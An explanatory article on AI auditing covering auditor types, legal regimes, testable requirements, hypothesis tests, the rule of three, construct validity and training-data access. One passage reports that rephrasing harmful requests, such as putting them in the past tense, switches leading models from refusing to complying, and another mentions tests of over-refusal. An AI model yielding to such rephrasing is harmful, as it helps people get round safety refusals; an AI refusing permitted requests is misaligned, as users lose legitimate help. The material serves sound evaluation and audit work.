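# Auditing AI systems: objectives, evidence and the limits of detection

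## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated requirement. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with the requirement and reports a finding. For example, a city might require that software for screening job applicants select men and women at similar rates. The auditor would collect the software's decisions on many applicants, calculate the two rates and report whether they differ by more than the rule allows.

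Published definitions mostly share this core. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) also requires a named target, an aim of holding someone to account, and an assessor separate from the team that engineered the system, though the assessor may work for the same company. Its survey therefore leaves out academic papers that studied fairness or safety without examining a real system. Requiring a named target is sensible, but independence is probably better treated as a matter of degree. The arithmetic in the hiring example comes out the same whoever does it, although who did it affects how far a reader should believe the report. A developer's structured check of its own product therefore counts here as an audit,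 though outsiders have little reason to take it on trust.

### The system under audit

Most of these systems contain a trained model, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means running the formula on a collection of examples, the training data, and adjusting the weights until the outputs are close to the wanted ones. A screening tool might be trained on ten years of job applications and a record of who was hired, which is one way old selection habits get into new software. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes two stages in training large language models, the kind used in chatbots. Developers first train the model to continue text, using a vast amount of writing from the internet, and then adapt it with a far smaller set of examples chosen for particular tasks. No programmer writes the resulting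 rules, so an auditor learns little about what the model will do from reading the source code.

A query is one input sent to the model, such as a job application, a photograph or a typed question, and the response is the model's output. The model's internals are its weights and the intermediate values it computes between input and output. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, arrange the response and internals by depth. For a model that sorts cases into yes and no, the prediction is at the surface. The raw score behind that prediction is one level deeper, followed by the hidden layers, which are successive rows of numbers that mean little without further analysis. Auditors differ greatly in how many of these levels they can examine.

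### Benchmarks, red-teaming and impact assessments

Several activities related to AI auditing use the same techniques, and people often use the names interchangeably, as Bogen notes in *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It yields a score, but a model can fail only once someone sets a threshold and gives a reason for it. Auditors often use benchmarks, and they risk missing whatever the benchmarks don't measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring whether errors fell evenly across demographic groups, although the systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The institute looked only after an outside audit,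 Gender Shades, had raised the matter, as Raji, Xu and colleagues recount in *Outsider Oversight* (2022).

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to provoke failures. Bogen points out that it serves two purposes. A team looking for harms that nobody has foreseen needs a wide mix of testers who are free to try anything, whereas a team testing a particular safeguard may do better with specialists and a strict protocol. In both cases, a successful attack shows that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use or whether that frequency breaches any requirement.

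An impact assessment is broader and looser. It covers how a system might affect people and whether the trade-offs are acceptable, and the organisation usually carries it out itself. Canada's federal institutions, for instance, fill in a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation before an automated decision system goes into production, by Cen and Alur's count. Some writers also divide impact assessments by timing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising another institute's taxonomy, separates risk assessment before launch from evaluation of the effects afterwards. Impact assessments and audits can overlap. Raji, Xu and colleagues illustrate third-party audits with a human rights impact assessment that Facebook engaged a non-profit to carry out on its entry into Myanmar.

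"Assessment" is the safest general term for audits and related activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way and distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms that a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a systematic assessment that can involve both.

### Where the practice comes from

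Auditing has two traditions, financial and safety, of which the financial is older. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word "audit" to the Latin for a hearing, which in Roman times was an official examination of oral accounts. The paper dates the modern practice from 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders wanted a check on the professional managers who ran large firms for them. Auditors at first compared past transactions with a fixed baseline, and from the 1980s they also examined a company's processes for risks that had not yet materialized. Safety auditing, which goes back to the factories of the Industrial Revolution, similarly compares what a business does with its own policies and legal duties.

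The other line descends from experiments that test whether landlords or employers discriminate. Researchers send them applicants who match in every relevant respect but differ in, say, race, and then count the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits the original audit studies to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s, though Mökander dates social scientists' use of the method to the 1950s. In a well-known example from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. The experiment would not have worked if the researchers had asked the employers for permission.

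In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed using this experiment to test online platforms. They opened with the case of SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and that travel agents later used to book flights on most airlines. Agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, and American's staff arranged the order so that this was often an American flight, even when it was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president told Congress that this was why it had built the system. Agents and competitors noticed the bias, but subtler patterns rarely show up in a single search, particularly on platforms that personalise their results, so Sandvig and colleagues argued for systematic testing. They also noted that an audit of an algorithm usually targets one named platform, whereas the housing studies estimated how common discrimination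 was among landlords in general.

Six years later, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) set out an end-to-end framework for internal algorithmic auditing. Birhane and colleagues observe that internal auditors take their practice from regulated industries such as finance, aerospace and medical devices, whereas audits of online platforms tend to cite social science.

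### Who audits

An internal auditor is part of the organisation being audited, the auditee. A commissioned auditor is an outsider whom the auditee hires, as companies hire accounting firms to audit their finances. An uncommissioned auditor is an outsider whom the auditee did not hire, such as a regulator, an academic or a journalist. For example, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program used in the US justice system to predict reoffending, and found bias against defendants of colour (cited in Verma, Padh and Thelisson, *Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

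These labels record only who hired whom. The more common terms, "external" and "third-party", are of little help because researchers use them in incompatible ways. For example, independent auditors check large online platforms every year under the EU's Digital Services Act. Cen and Alur class these auditors as external, while Birhane and colleagues class them as internal because they have a contract with the platform, and keep "external" for auditors with no contract.

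| Source | Auditor on the auditee's staff | Outsider the auditee hires | Outsider the auditee did not hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| Raji, Xu and colleagues | first-party, internal | third-party, yet internal | external |
| Brundage and colleagues | internal | third-party | third-party |
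| Usage here | internal | commissioned | uncommissioned |

Raji, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the confusion and advise looking at the actual arrangements instead. They add that, by convention, investigations by journalists, academics and non-profits are not called "audits". That convention would exclude some of the most productive work in the field, including Gender Shades, and neither Cen and Alur nor Birhane and colleagues follow it.

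Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. For example, a government department that buys an AI product may hire a firm to test it for bias. The firm is uncommissioned because the seller did not hire it, but the purchase contract may give it much more leverage than a journalist has. Uncommissioned auditors generally choose their own questions, but they struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues warn that these auditors are exposed to retaliation from the companies they examine.

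### When an audit happens and what it examines

Cen and Alur divide audits into retrospective and prospective. A retrospective audit examines what a system has already done, such as a year of a screening tool's decisions. It may follow a particular incident, recur on a schedule or run continuously. A prospective audit takes place before release or after a major change, or tests the system on situations that have not yet arisen. The division therefore depends more on the evidence than on the timing. An auditor who sends invented matched résumés to a tool already in use is working prospectively, because the résumés do not come from real applicants. Invented cases let the auditor vary one thing at a time and examine rare or extreme situations, while past records show what happened to actual people, but only after any harm has been done.

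Audits also differ in what they examine. The public uses language models through products, and one model may underlie many of them, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that summarises job applications. Each product adds its own instructions, filters and interface. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues therefore proposed three layers of audit. Governance audits examine the company that designs and distributes the model, model audits examine the model itself after its initial training and before release, and application audits examine the products built on it. Findings from each layer inform the others, so if a model audit finds a weakness, the auditor of a product has to look for it there. Mökander and colleagues reasoned that nobody can fully judge a general-purpose model apart from its context of use, and that checking every product separately would miss faults common to all of them.

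The scheme dates from the months after ChatGPT's launch, and its examples are models such as GPT-3. Later proposals keep the layers and put more weight on the company. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits of developers within a year of the state of the art should cover the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and information security. They include models that only the company's staff use, since a model can do harm without reaching a customer. They call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole. They also want audits to continue after release, because a finding can go out of date within days or weeks.

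Some audits examine things that fit none of the layers. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of which examined the datasets that developers use for training or testing. Others examined the context around a system. For example, one team held workshops with families and front-line workers to learn how child welfare algorithms affected them.

### Audit regimes as of December 2026

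Many laws and commitments now involve audits or similar assessments. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act covers the largest platforms and search engines, the AI Act includes conformity assessments for high-risk systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation includes impact assessments. Cen and Alur also list Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the California Consumer Privacy Act, and Verma and colleagues describe China's Interim Measures for generative AI services. Three US states added laws in 2026, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 on verification bodies and a register of auditors, and Virginia passed HB 797, which commissions a study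 of licensing. The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Most recently, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed under a White House accord to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

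## Turning an audit's objective into a requirement that can be tested

An agreement to hire safety auditors, like the one six AI companies made in 2026, leaves open what the auditors should establish and what they will have to work with. The audit objective is what they should establish, such as whether a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates. Audit inputs are what they receive or collect, including data, computing power, documents, interviews and access to the model. Policy debate has centred on access to the model, but nobody can say how much access is enough without knowing the audit's objective. Goyal and colleagues therefore begin their framework by choosing the attribute to measure and a score for how well the auditor measures it, and only then vary the inputs.

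Suppose a law requires developers only to disclose their training data. An auditor who learns that women sent only 20% of the applications in a hiring tool's training data has good reason to test the tool for bias. She does not yet have a finding, because the same data can produce many different models, depending on the learning algorithm and its settings. Cen and Alur point out that these models may differ in accuracy, fairness and almost anything else an auditor cares about. For the same reason, they expect developers to get around most fixed rules about what training data must look like. Disclosure can still serve other objectives, such as checking where a company got its data and how it protects privacy, but an auditor can fail a company on such an objective only if the law states it.

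The opposite fault is an objective with no measure. If a law requires only that hiring tools be unbiased, one auditor may compare selection rates while another checks whether similar applicants get similar scores, so the same tool can pass one audit and fail the other. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Yet Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that the Act gives no operational specification for a robustness audit. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find the same gap in the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and in the Council of Europe's AI convention. *Computational Compliance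 for AI Regulation* (2026) cites several critics who think compliance with the AI Act may be impossible to measure, because nobody agrees on benchmarks for concepts such as bias.

Legislators have some excuse for not setting a number, since no single one would suit every system. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes that the company declare a number and justify it. The required pass rate is then either a floor for the whole domain or the robustness the company claimed in its documentation minus a declared tolerable drop, whichever is higher. A company that claimed 95% and declared a tolerable drop of 3 points would have to reach 92%, unless the floor was higher. Outsiders can then dispute a specific figure. But the company also has a motive to claim less, so the requirement depends mostly on the floor, which someone else has to set.

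### Specifying the requirement

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes good audit criteria as conditions that an auditor can verify and that allow an unambiguous opinion. Turning a broad objective into such criteria requires six choices. The table shows these choices for two invented cases.

| Choice | Hiring tool | Medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Selects men and women at similar rates | States drug doses correctly |
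| Measure | Difference between the two selection rates | Share of dose answers that contradict the official reference |
| Population of cases | Everyone who applied for the employer's warehouse jobs in 2026 | All questions about doses that users send in a month |
| Threshold | At most 5 percentage points | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Tolerated error rates | 5% chance of failing a compliant tool; 10% chance of missing a 10-point gap | 5% chance of passing a chatbot that exceeds the limit |
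| Decision rule | Fail the tool if the data put the gap above 5 points with 95% confidence | Pass the chatbot if 3,000 randomly drawn questions produce no wrong dose |

A testable requirement must specify which system it applies to, as well as the property that system should have. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Cen and Alur note that the rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. A recruiter who reads the tool's rankings might favor one sex even if the tool ranks men and women evenly.

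Choosing a measure includes deciding what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew 9,000 responses from each of several language models and counted failures in three ways: harmful responses only, harmful responses plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Google's Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Which model looks worse can therefore depend on how the grading instructions define failure.

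The requirement should specify the population to be tested. This is easy to neglect, and it can leave the auditee a lot of freedom over whom the audit covers. Under Local Law 144, an employer may leave some periods out of its records if it says so publicly. The auditor may not infer an applicant's sex or race, so the analysis excludes people who did not state theirs. The requirement should also specify the test conditions. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy when the pictures contain random noise of a stated severity. Passing that test would not show that the classifier is accurate on foggy or blurred pictures.

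The requirement then needs a threshold, which engineering cannot supply. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before anyone runs a test. They compare this with setting a speed limit, which means accepting some number of accidents, and with aviation, where critical functions such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which classifies gaps in AI Act compliance, treats a missing threshold as a defect in its own right. It includes in this category relative standards such as "better than baseline" and thresholds that cover only the model and not the system around it.

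A threshold of zero is usually a mistake. With half a million men and half a million women, an auditor could reliably detect the difference between selection rates of 30% and 29.5%, which few people would call discrimination. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance instead of whether it exists.

The next step is to set tolerated error rates, because any sample can mislead. A false positive is a finding of a breach where there is none, and a false negative is a failure to find a real one. Tang and colleagues distinguish two uses of an audit according to which error is worse. An authority that certifies a violation may impose a penalty, so it should avoid false positives. A company screening its own product for early warnings can tolerate some false positives and should worry more about false negatives. They build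 different statistical tests for the two uses, and warn against treating a screening alert as a certified violation.

The last choice is the decision rule, which turns the evidence into a verdict. The auditor should write it down before seeing the data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends publicly registering the harms, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance, so that nobody can reframe a disappointing result.

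### Compliance as an inequality

Cen and Alur put the first four choices into one expression. Call the system *f*, and let *g* be a function that takes a system and returns a number. The system complies when *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. They give three examples:

- **Maximum loss.** *g*(*f*) = max ℓ(*f*(*x*), *x*) − η, where the maximum runs over every input *x* in some set *S*. The loss ℓ scores how bad the response to *x* is, and η is the worst score allowed. If ℓ is the toxicity of a reply on a scale from 0 to 1 and η is 0.8, then a single reply scoring 0.9 puts the system in breach.
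- **Group fairness.** *g*(*f*) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η. With rates of 30% and 26% and an η of 5 points, *g*(*f*) is −1 point and the tool complies. If the second rate were 22%, *g*(*f*) would be +3 points and the tool would not.
- **Individual fairness.** Similar people should get similar results, so *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *L* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) for every pair of people *x* and *x*′. Here *d* is the distance between the people, *D* is the distance between their results, and *L* limits how fast results may change as people differ. In the standard form, *g*(*f*) = max(*D*/*d*) − *L*. If *L* is 2 and two applicants differ by 0.1 in relevant qualifications, their scores may differ by at most 0.2.

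Writing the requirement in formal notation makes explicit the choices that ordinary wording leaves unstated. To define *d*, someone has to decide which differences between applicants are relevant and how much each one counts. People who agree on individual fairness in general may disagree about those decisions.

Group fairness concerns averages, which an auditor can estimate from a random sample with a calculable error. The other two requirements concern the worst case. One bad response proves a breach, but no number of good responses from a sample proves that the maximum is below the limit, because the worst input may be one the auditor did not try. An auditor cannot try every input to a chatbot that accepts any text, so they must either find another kind of proof or replace "never" with "at most this often".

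### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes that a null hypothesis is true and rejects it only if the evidence would be very surprising under that hypothesis. Their test has four parts. The evidence is the auditor's data. The decision rule maps that evidence to a verdict. The tolerance is the highest false positive rate that the auditor will accept, often 5%. The model is a set of assumptions about how the evidence came about, for instance that the applicants in the records are a random draw from all applicants. Without such assumptions, neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate has a meaning.

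The null hypothesis can be compliance, *g*(*f*) ≤ 0, as a criminal court presumes innocence. It can also be non-compliance, *g*(*f*) > 0, in which case the auditee must show that its system meets the requirement. The choice can reverse the verdict. The table applies both presumptions to the invented hiring tool, whose selection rates are allowed to differ by at most 5 points. The range runs from a lower to an upper bound, each at 95% confidence.

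| Records | Observed gap | Range for the true gap | Presuming compliance | Presuming non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 men, 200 women | 8 points | 0.8 to 15.2 | pass | fail |
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 8 points | 6.6 to 9.4 | fail | fail |
| 200 men, 200 women | 2 points | −5.5 to 9.5 | pass | fail |
| 5,000 men, 5,000 women | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 | pass | pass |

Under a presumption of compliance, the tool fails only if the whole range lies above 5 points. An employer with a real gap of 8 points passes if it hands over 400 records and fails if it hands over 10,000, so it has an incentive to hand over few. An employer with a gap of 2 points passes either way, so it has no reason to supply more. Cen and Alur make this criticism of Local Law 144, which does not state the presumption or the period that the records must cover. If auditors presume compliance, employers therefore do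 best by releasing as little as possible.

Under a presumption of non-compliance, the tool passes only if the whole range lies below 5 points, so the employer with the fair tool will now want to release all its records. This disadvantages small employers, because one that has only ever had 400 applicants cannot pass with a 2-point gap, however fair its tool is. Cen and Alur would let the choice of presumption vary with context. Presuming non-compliance seems easiest to defend where the auditee holds the evidence and a missed breach would do serious harm.

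Another statistical problem with Local Law 144 is that its rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant". A significant result is one that would be surprising if the null hypothesis were true, so it can only count against the null. If the null is compliance and the tool does comply, any significant result is a false positive. A non-significant result, such as the 8-point gap in the first row of the table, doesn't confirm compliance either, because a tiny sample almost always produces one. An auditor who wants statistically significant evidence of compliance has to make non-compliance the null and set a tolerance above zero, because no finite sample can show that two rates are exactly equal.

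Gathering data until the result becomes significant makes a false finding more likely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who checks after every new case and stops at the first significant result is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. A hiring tool whose gap was exactly 5 points would comply with the requirement but would still eventually fail the test.

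A third verdict would avoid some of this trouble. Tang and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound on the gap and compare it with the tolerance. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, they certify a violation. If the bound is positive but within the tolerance, they report evidence of a gap but not of a violation. This verdict describes the first row of the table much better than "pass" does.

Both error rates also affect how much evidence a negative finding provides. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against the same 90% of unsafe models but 85% of safe ones, five failures together lower the odds by a factor of less than eight. An auditor can therefore learn little from a published attack success rate without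 the rate against safe models, which is harder to measure because someone first has to find a model known to be safe.

### What a clean test establishes

Safety audits often find no failures. If *n* independent tests all pass, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

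This is the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the exact method behind it to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Doctors adopted the short form after Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications.

Three thousand tests without a failure are thus consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would produce 10,000 failures a day. The system may fail much less often, or never, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000 failures a day.

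Kaur applies the same arithmetic to published sets of test prompts. If a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest of the eight test suites in the comparison, the bound is 0.14%. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time and all 2,100 prompts 12% of the time. A model that fails once in 100 requests would pass all 520 only 0.5% of the time. Kaur reasonably concludes that benchmarks of this size provide good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about rare ones.

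How rare a failure the audit must rule out depends on how bad an error would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts with even odds on whether a model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, and who regards releasing the worse model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A run with no harmful responses must then shift the odds a hundredfold toward the lower rate, which takes 915 prompts. It takes 9,204 prompts if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 92,097 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%.

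Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the standards of aviation. If each test stood for one hour of operation, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure. Levy and Perl adopt that rate for an automatic braking system and suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. When failures are rare, this formula requires far more samples than the rule of three. At the 99% confidence they specify, it requires at least 2 billion billion. Their braking example illustrates how to state a requirement, but nobody could carry out the test at that threshold.

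The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent, and test prompts rarely are. They are often variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 900 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers statistical models that represent the clustering directly.

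A report must also make clear what it counts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, and its model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of the prompts had drawn a response worse than a fixed refusal. Readers can estimate the failure rate per prompt, which lies between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence, but not the rate per response, which is what a user experiences.

Above all, the auditor has to test the system on inputs like those it will get in real use, because a clean result bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input tested. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong doses only when people ask in Portuguese. If 1% of the test questions are in Portuguese and 60% of the real ones are, the test gives almost no evidence about the failures that users will meet. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark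 prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds, because their designers meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, an auditor who wants to apply the rule of three to deployment has to justify treating the test inputs as representative of real ones. Even if they are, the result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test.

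### Whether the measure captures the objective

An auditor could meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to. Cronbach and Meehl formalised the idea in the 1950s, and researchers have recently applied it to AI for a practical reason. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts it, policymakers care whether a system can do mathematics, and its score on a particular mathematics benchmark interests them only as a sign of that ability.

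*Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) list much the same kinds of evidence about a test's validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important parts of the construct, so a test of dosing advice that left out children's doses would lack it. A test has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside standard, such as how often pharmacists had to correct the chatbot's answers in practice. Convergent evidence comes from agreement with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant evidence from a lack of agreement with tests of different things. If scores on a safety test rose and fell with scores on a reading test, the safety test might mostly be measuring reading.

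Two of the eight safety suites that Kaur examined do not measure harmful behaviour. XSTest includes 250 safe prompts that show whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. People nevertheless cite both as evidence that a model is safe to release. Other tests measure whether a model refuses particular wordings. Levy and Perl cite an experiment in which small changes of phrasing switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. A model that refuses a request in the present tense but grants it in the past tense would get a perfect score on a test written entirely in the present tense.

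A bad measure can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeating the test won't fix the problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recommends defining the concept before building a measure, and notes that the right concept depends on the purpose. A software engineer who tests a model's mathematical ability wants to know whether it will be accurate in an application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with human thinking. In an audit, the legal or public purpose of the requirement has to determine the concept. If a hiring rule is meant to ensure equal treatment of equally qualified people, equal selection rates are an imperfect measure, since an employer could equalise the rates by rejecting qualified men at random.

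*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles presenting language model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27%, convenience played a part in choosing the test items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) says that benchmark documentation often doesn't state explicitly what the benchmark is meant to measure and offers little evidence on individual test items. An auditor who uses an existing benchmark therefore often has to make the case for its validity from scratch.

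### Testing many properties at once

Most audits test more than one thing. Local Law 144, for example, requires figures by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a system that only just complies, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that all 20 come out right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The auditor will therefore wrongly report at least one breach 64% of the time. An auditee that knows this can dismiss a genuine finding as a false positive.

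The simplest remedy is to divide the tolerated error by the number of tests. If the tolerated error is 5% and there are 20 tests, each one gets a false positive rate of 0.25%, and the chance of any false positive is at most 5% even if the tests are related. This raises the risk of missing real breaches. For safety tests that find no failures, the auditor must replace the upper bound of 3/*n* with about 6/*n* to hold all 20 bounds at once with 95% confidence, which roughly doubles the number of trials needed for the same bound.

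A less strict method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags raised. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to audits of many groups. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the system complied. She sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 2 × 0.05/*m*, and so on. She finds the last one at or below its limit and flags that group and all those before it. With five groups and p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.027, 0.20 and 0.60, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so she flags three groups. Dividing the 0.05 equally among the groups would have flagged only one. Tang and colleagues prove that this method works for their own test when the groups do not overlap. An audit under Local Law 144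 compares women, Black applicants and Black women, groups that overlap, so the auditor cannot rely on that proof alone.

Under a presumption of non-compliance, a system must demonstrate compliance on all 20 properties. A system that breaches even one should fail, and the chance of wrongly passing it stays at 5% without any correction for multiple tests. But if a compliant system passes each test 90% of the time and the tests are independent, it passes all 20 only 12% of the time. A regulator who wants to reverse the burden of proof on many properties will have to pay for, or require, much larger samples.

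Repeating an audit over time adds more tests. Cen and Alur warn that reusing the same data in later audits invalidates the usual guarantees, and that errors still accumulate even when each audit uses fresh data. The problem is worst when the auditor chooses each test after seeing the last result. Most people who look for failures work this way, often with only 10 to 50 cases in total.

Zhou and colleagues handle this by treating the audit as a series of bets. For example, a model might be required to answer at least 90% of questions correctly in every sizeable group of cases. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets that accuracy in some group is only 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the model meets the requirement, no strategy can be expected to make money, and her chance of ever reaching 20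 dollars is at most 5%, whichever groups she picks and whenever she stops. Reaching 20 dollars therefore counts as a finding that the model fails the requirement, at the usual 5% tolerance for false alarms. Three wrong answers in a row at the start would be enough. In their experiments, the method sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

A pass is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues run a second test alongside the first, whose null hypothesis is that this auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing group. Rejecting it shows that the strategy will not find one. Concluding that no failing group exists also requires a strategy good enough to find one whenever there is one. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with such a strategy, the two conclusions coincide as the testing budget grows. Random sampling combined with a suitable statistical model meets this requirement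 in the long run, but a short list of trick questions chosen by an expert does not.

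## What auditors can be given, and what each kind of evidence can show

Besides sampling a model's answers, an auditor may receive the data and methods that produced the model, the model itself, or the company's internal records. Each of these can support some findings but not others, and each exposes something that the company, its users or the public may have good reason to protect.

### What went into the model

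An auditor with access to the training data can check where the company got it, whether the company had permission to use it, and whether it contains harmful material. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and sexual content, including child abuse material, that earlier checks had missed. Sharing the data with auditors could expose any personal information it contains and let competitors copy the way the company selected and cleaned it.

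But training data doesn't determine how the system behaves, since the same data can produce many different models, a problem researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose an employer's records cover 500 men and 500 women who were past applicants. One model trained on these records favours people with long, unbroken careers, and another favours high scores on a skills test. Each reproduces 900 of the 1,000 past decisions, but the first selects 30% of men and 20% of women, while the second selects 25% of each. An auditor who has only the records can't tell which model the developer has. Knowing the training method doesn't fully solve the problem, since training usually starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to a different model.

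The training procedure includes the type of model, the developer's quality checks and the objective, which is the score that training tries to improve. Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind its News Feed gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

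An auditor who read Facebook's objective in 2017 could have asked why one reaction was worth five likes. Cen and Alur think the question might have led Facebook to justify the weighting or drop it. But the auditor would have found only an incentive, and she would also have needed records of what the feed promoted to show that it was spreading more misinformation. Companies guard this input closely, and Cen and Alur consider it arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model.

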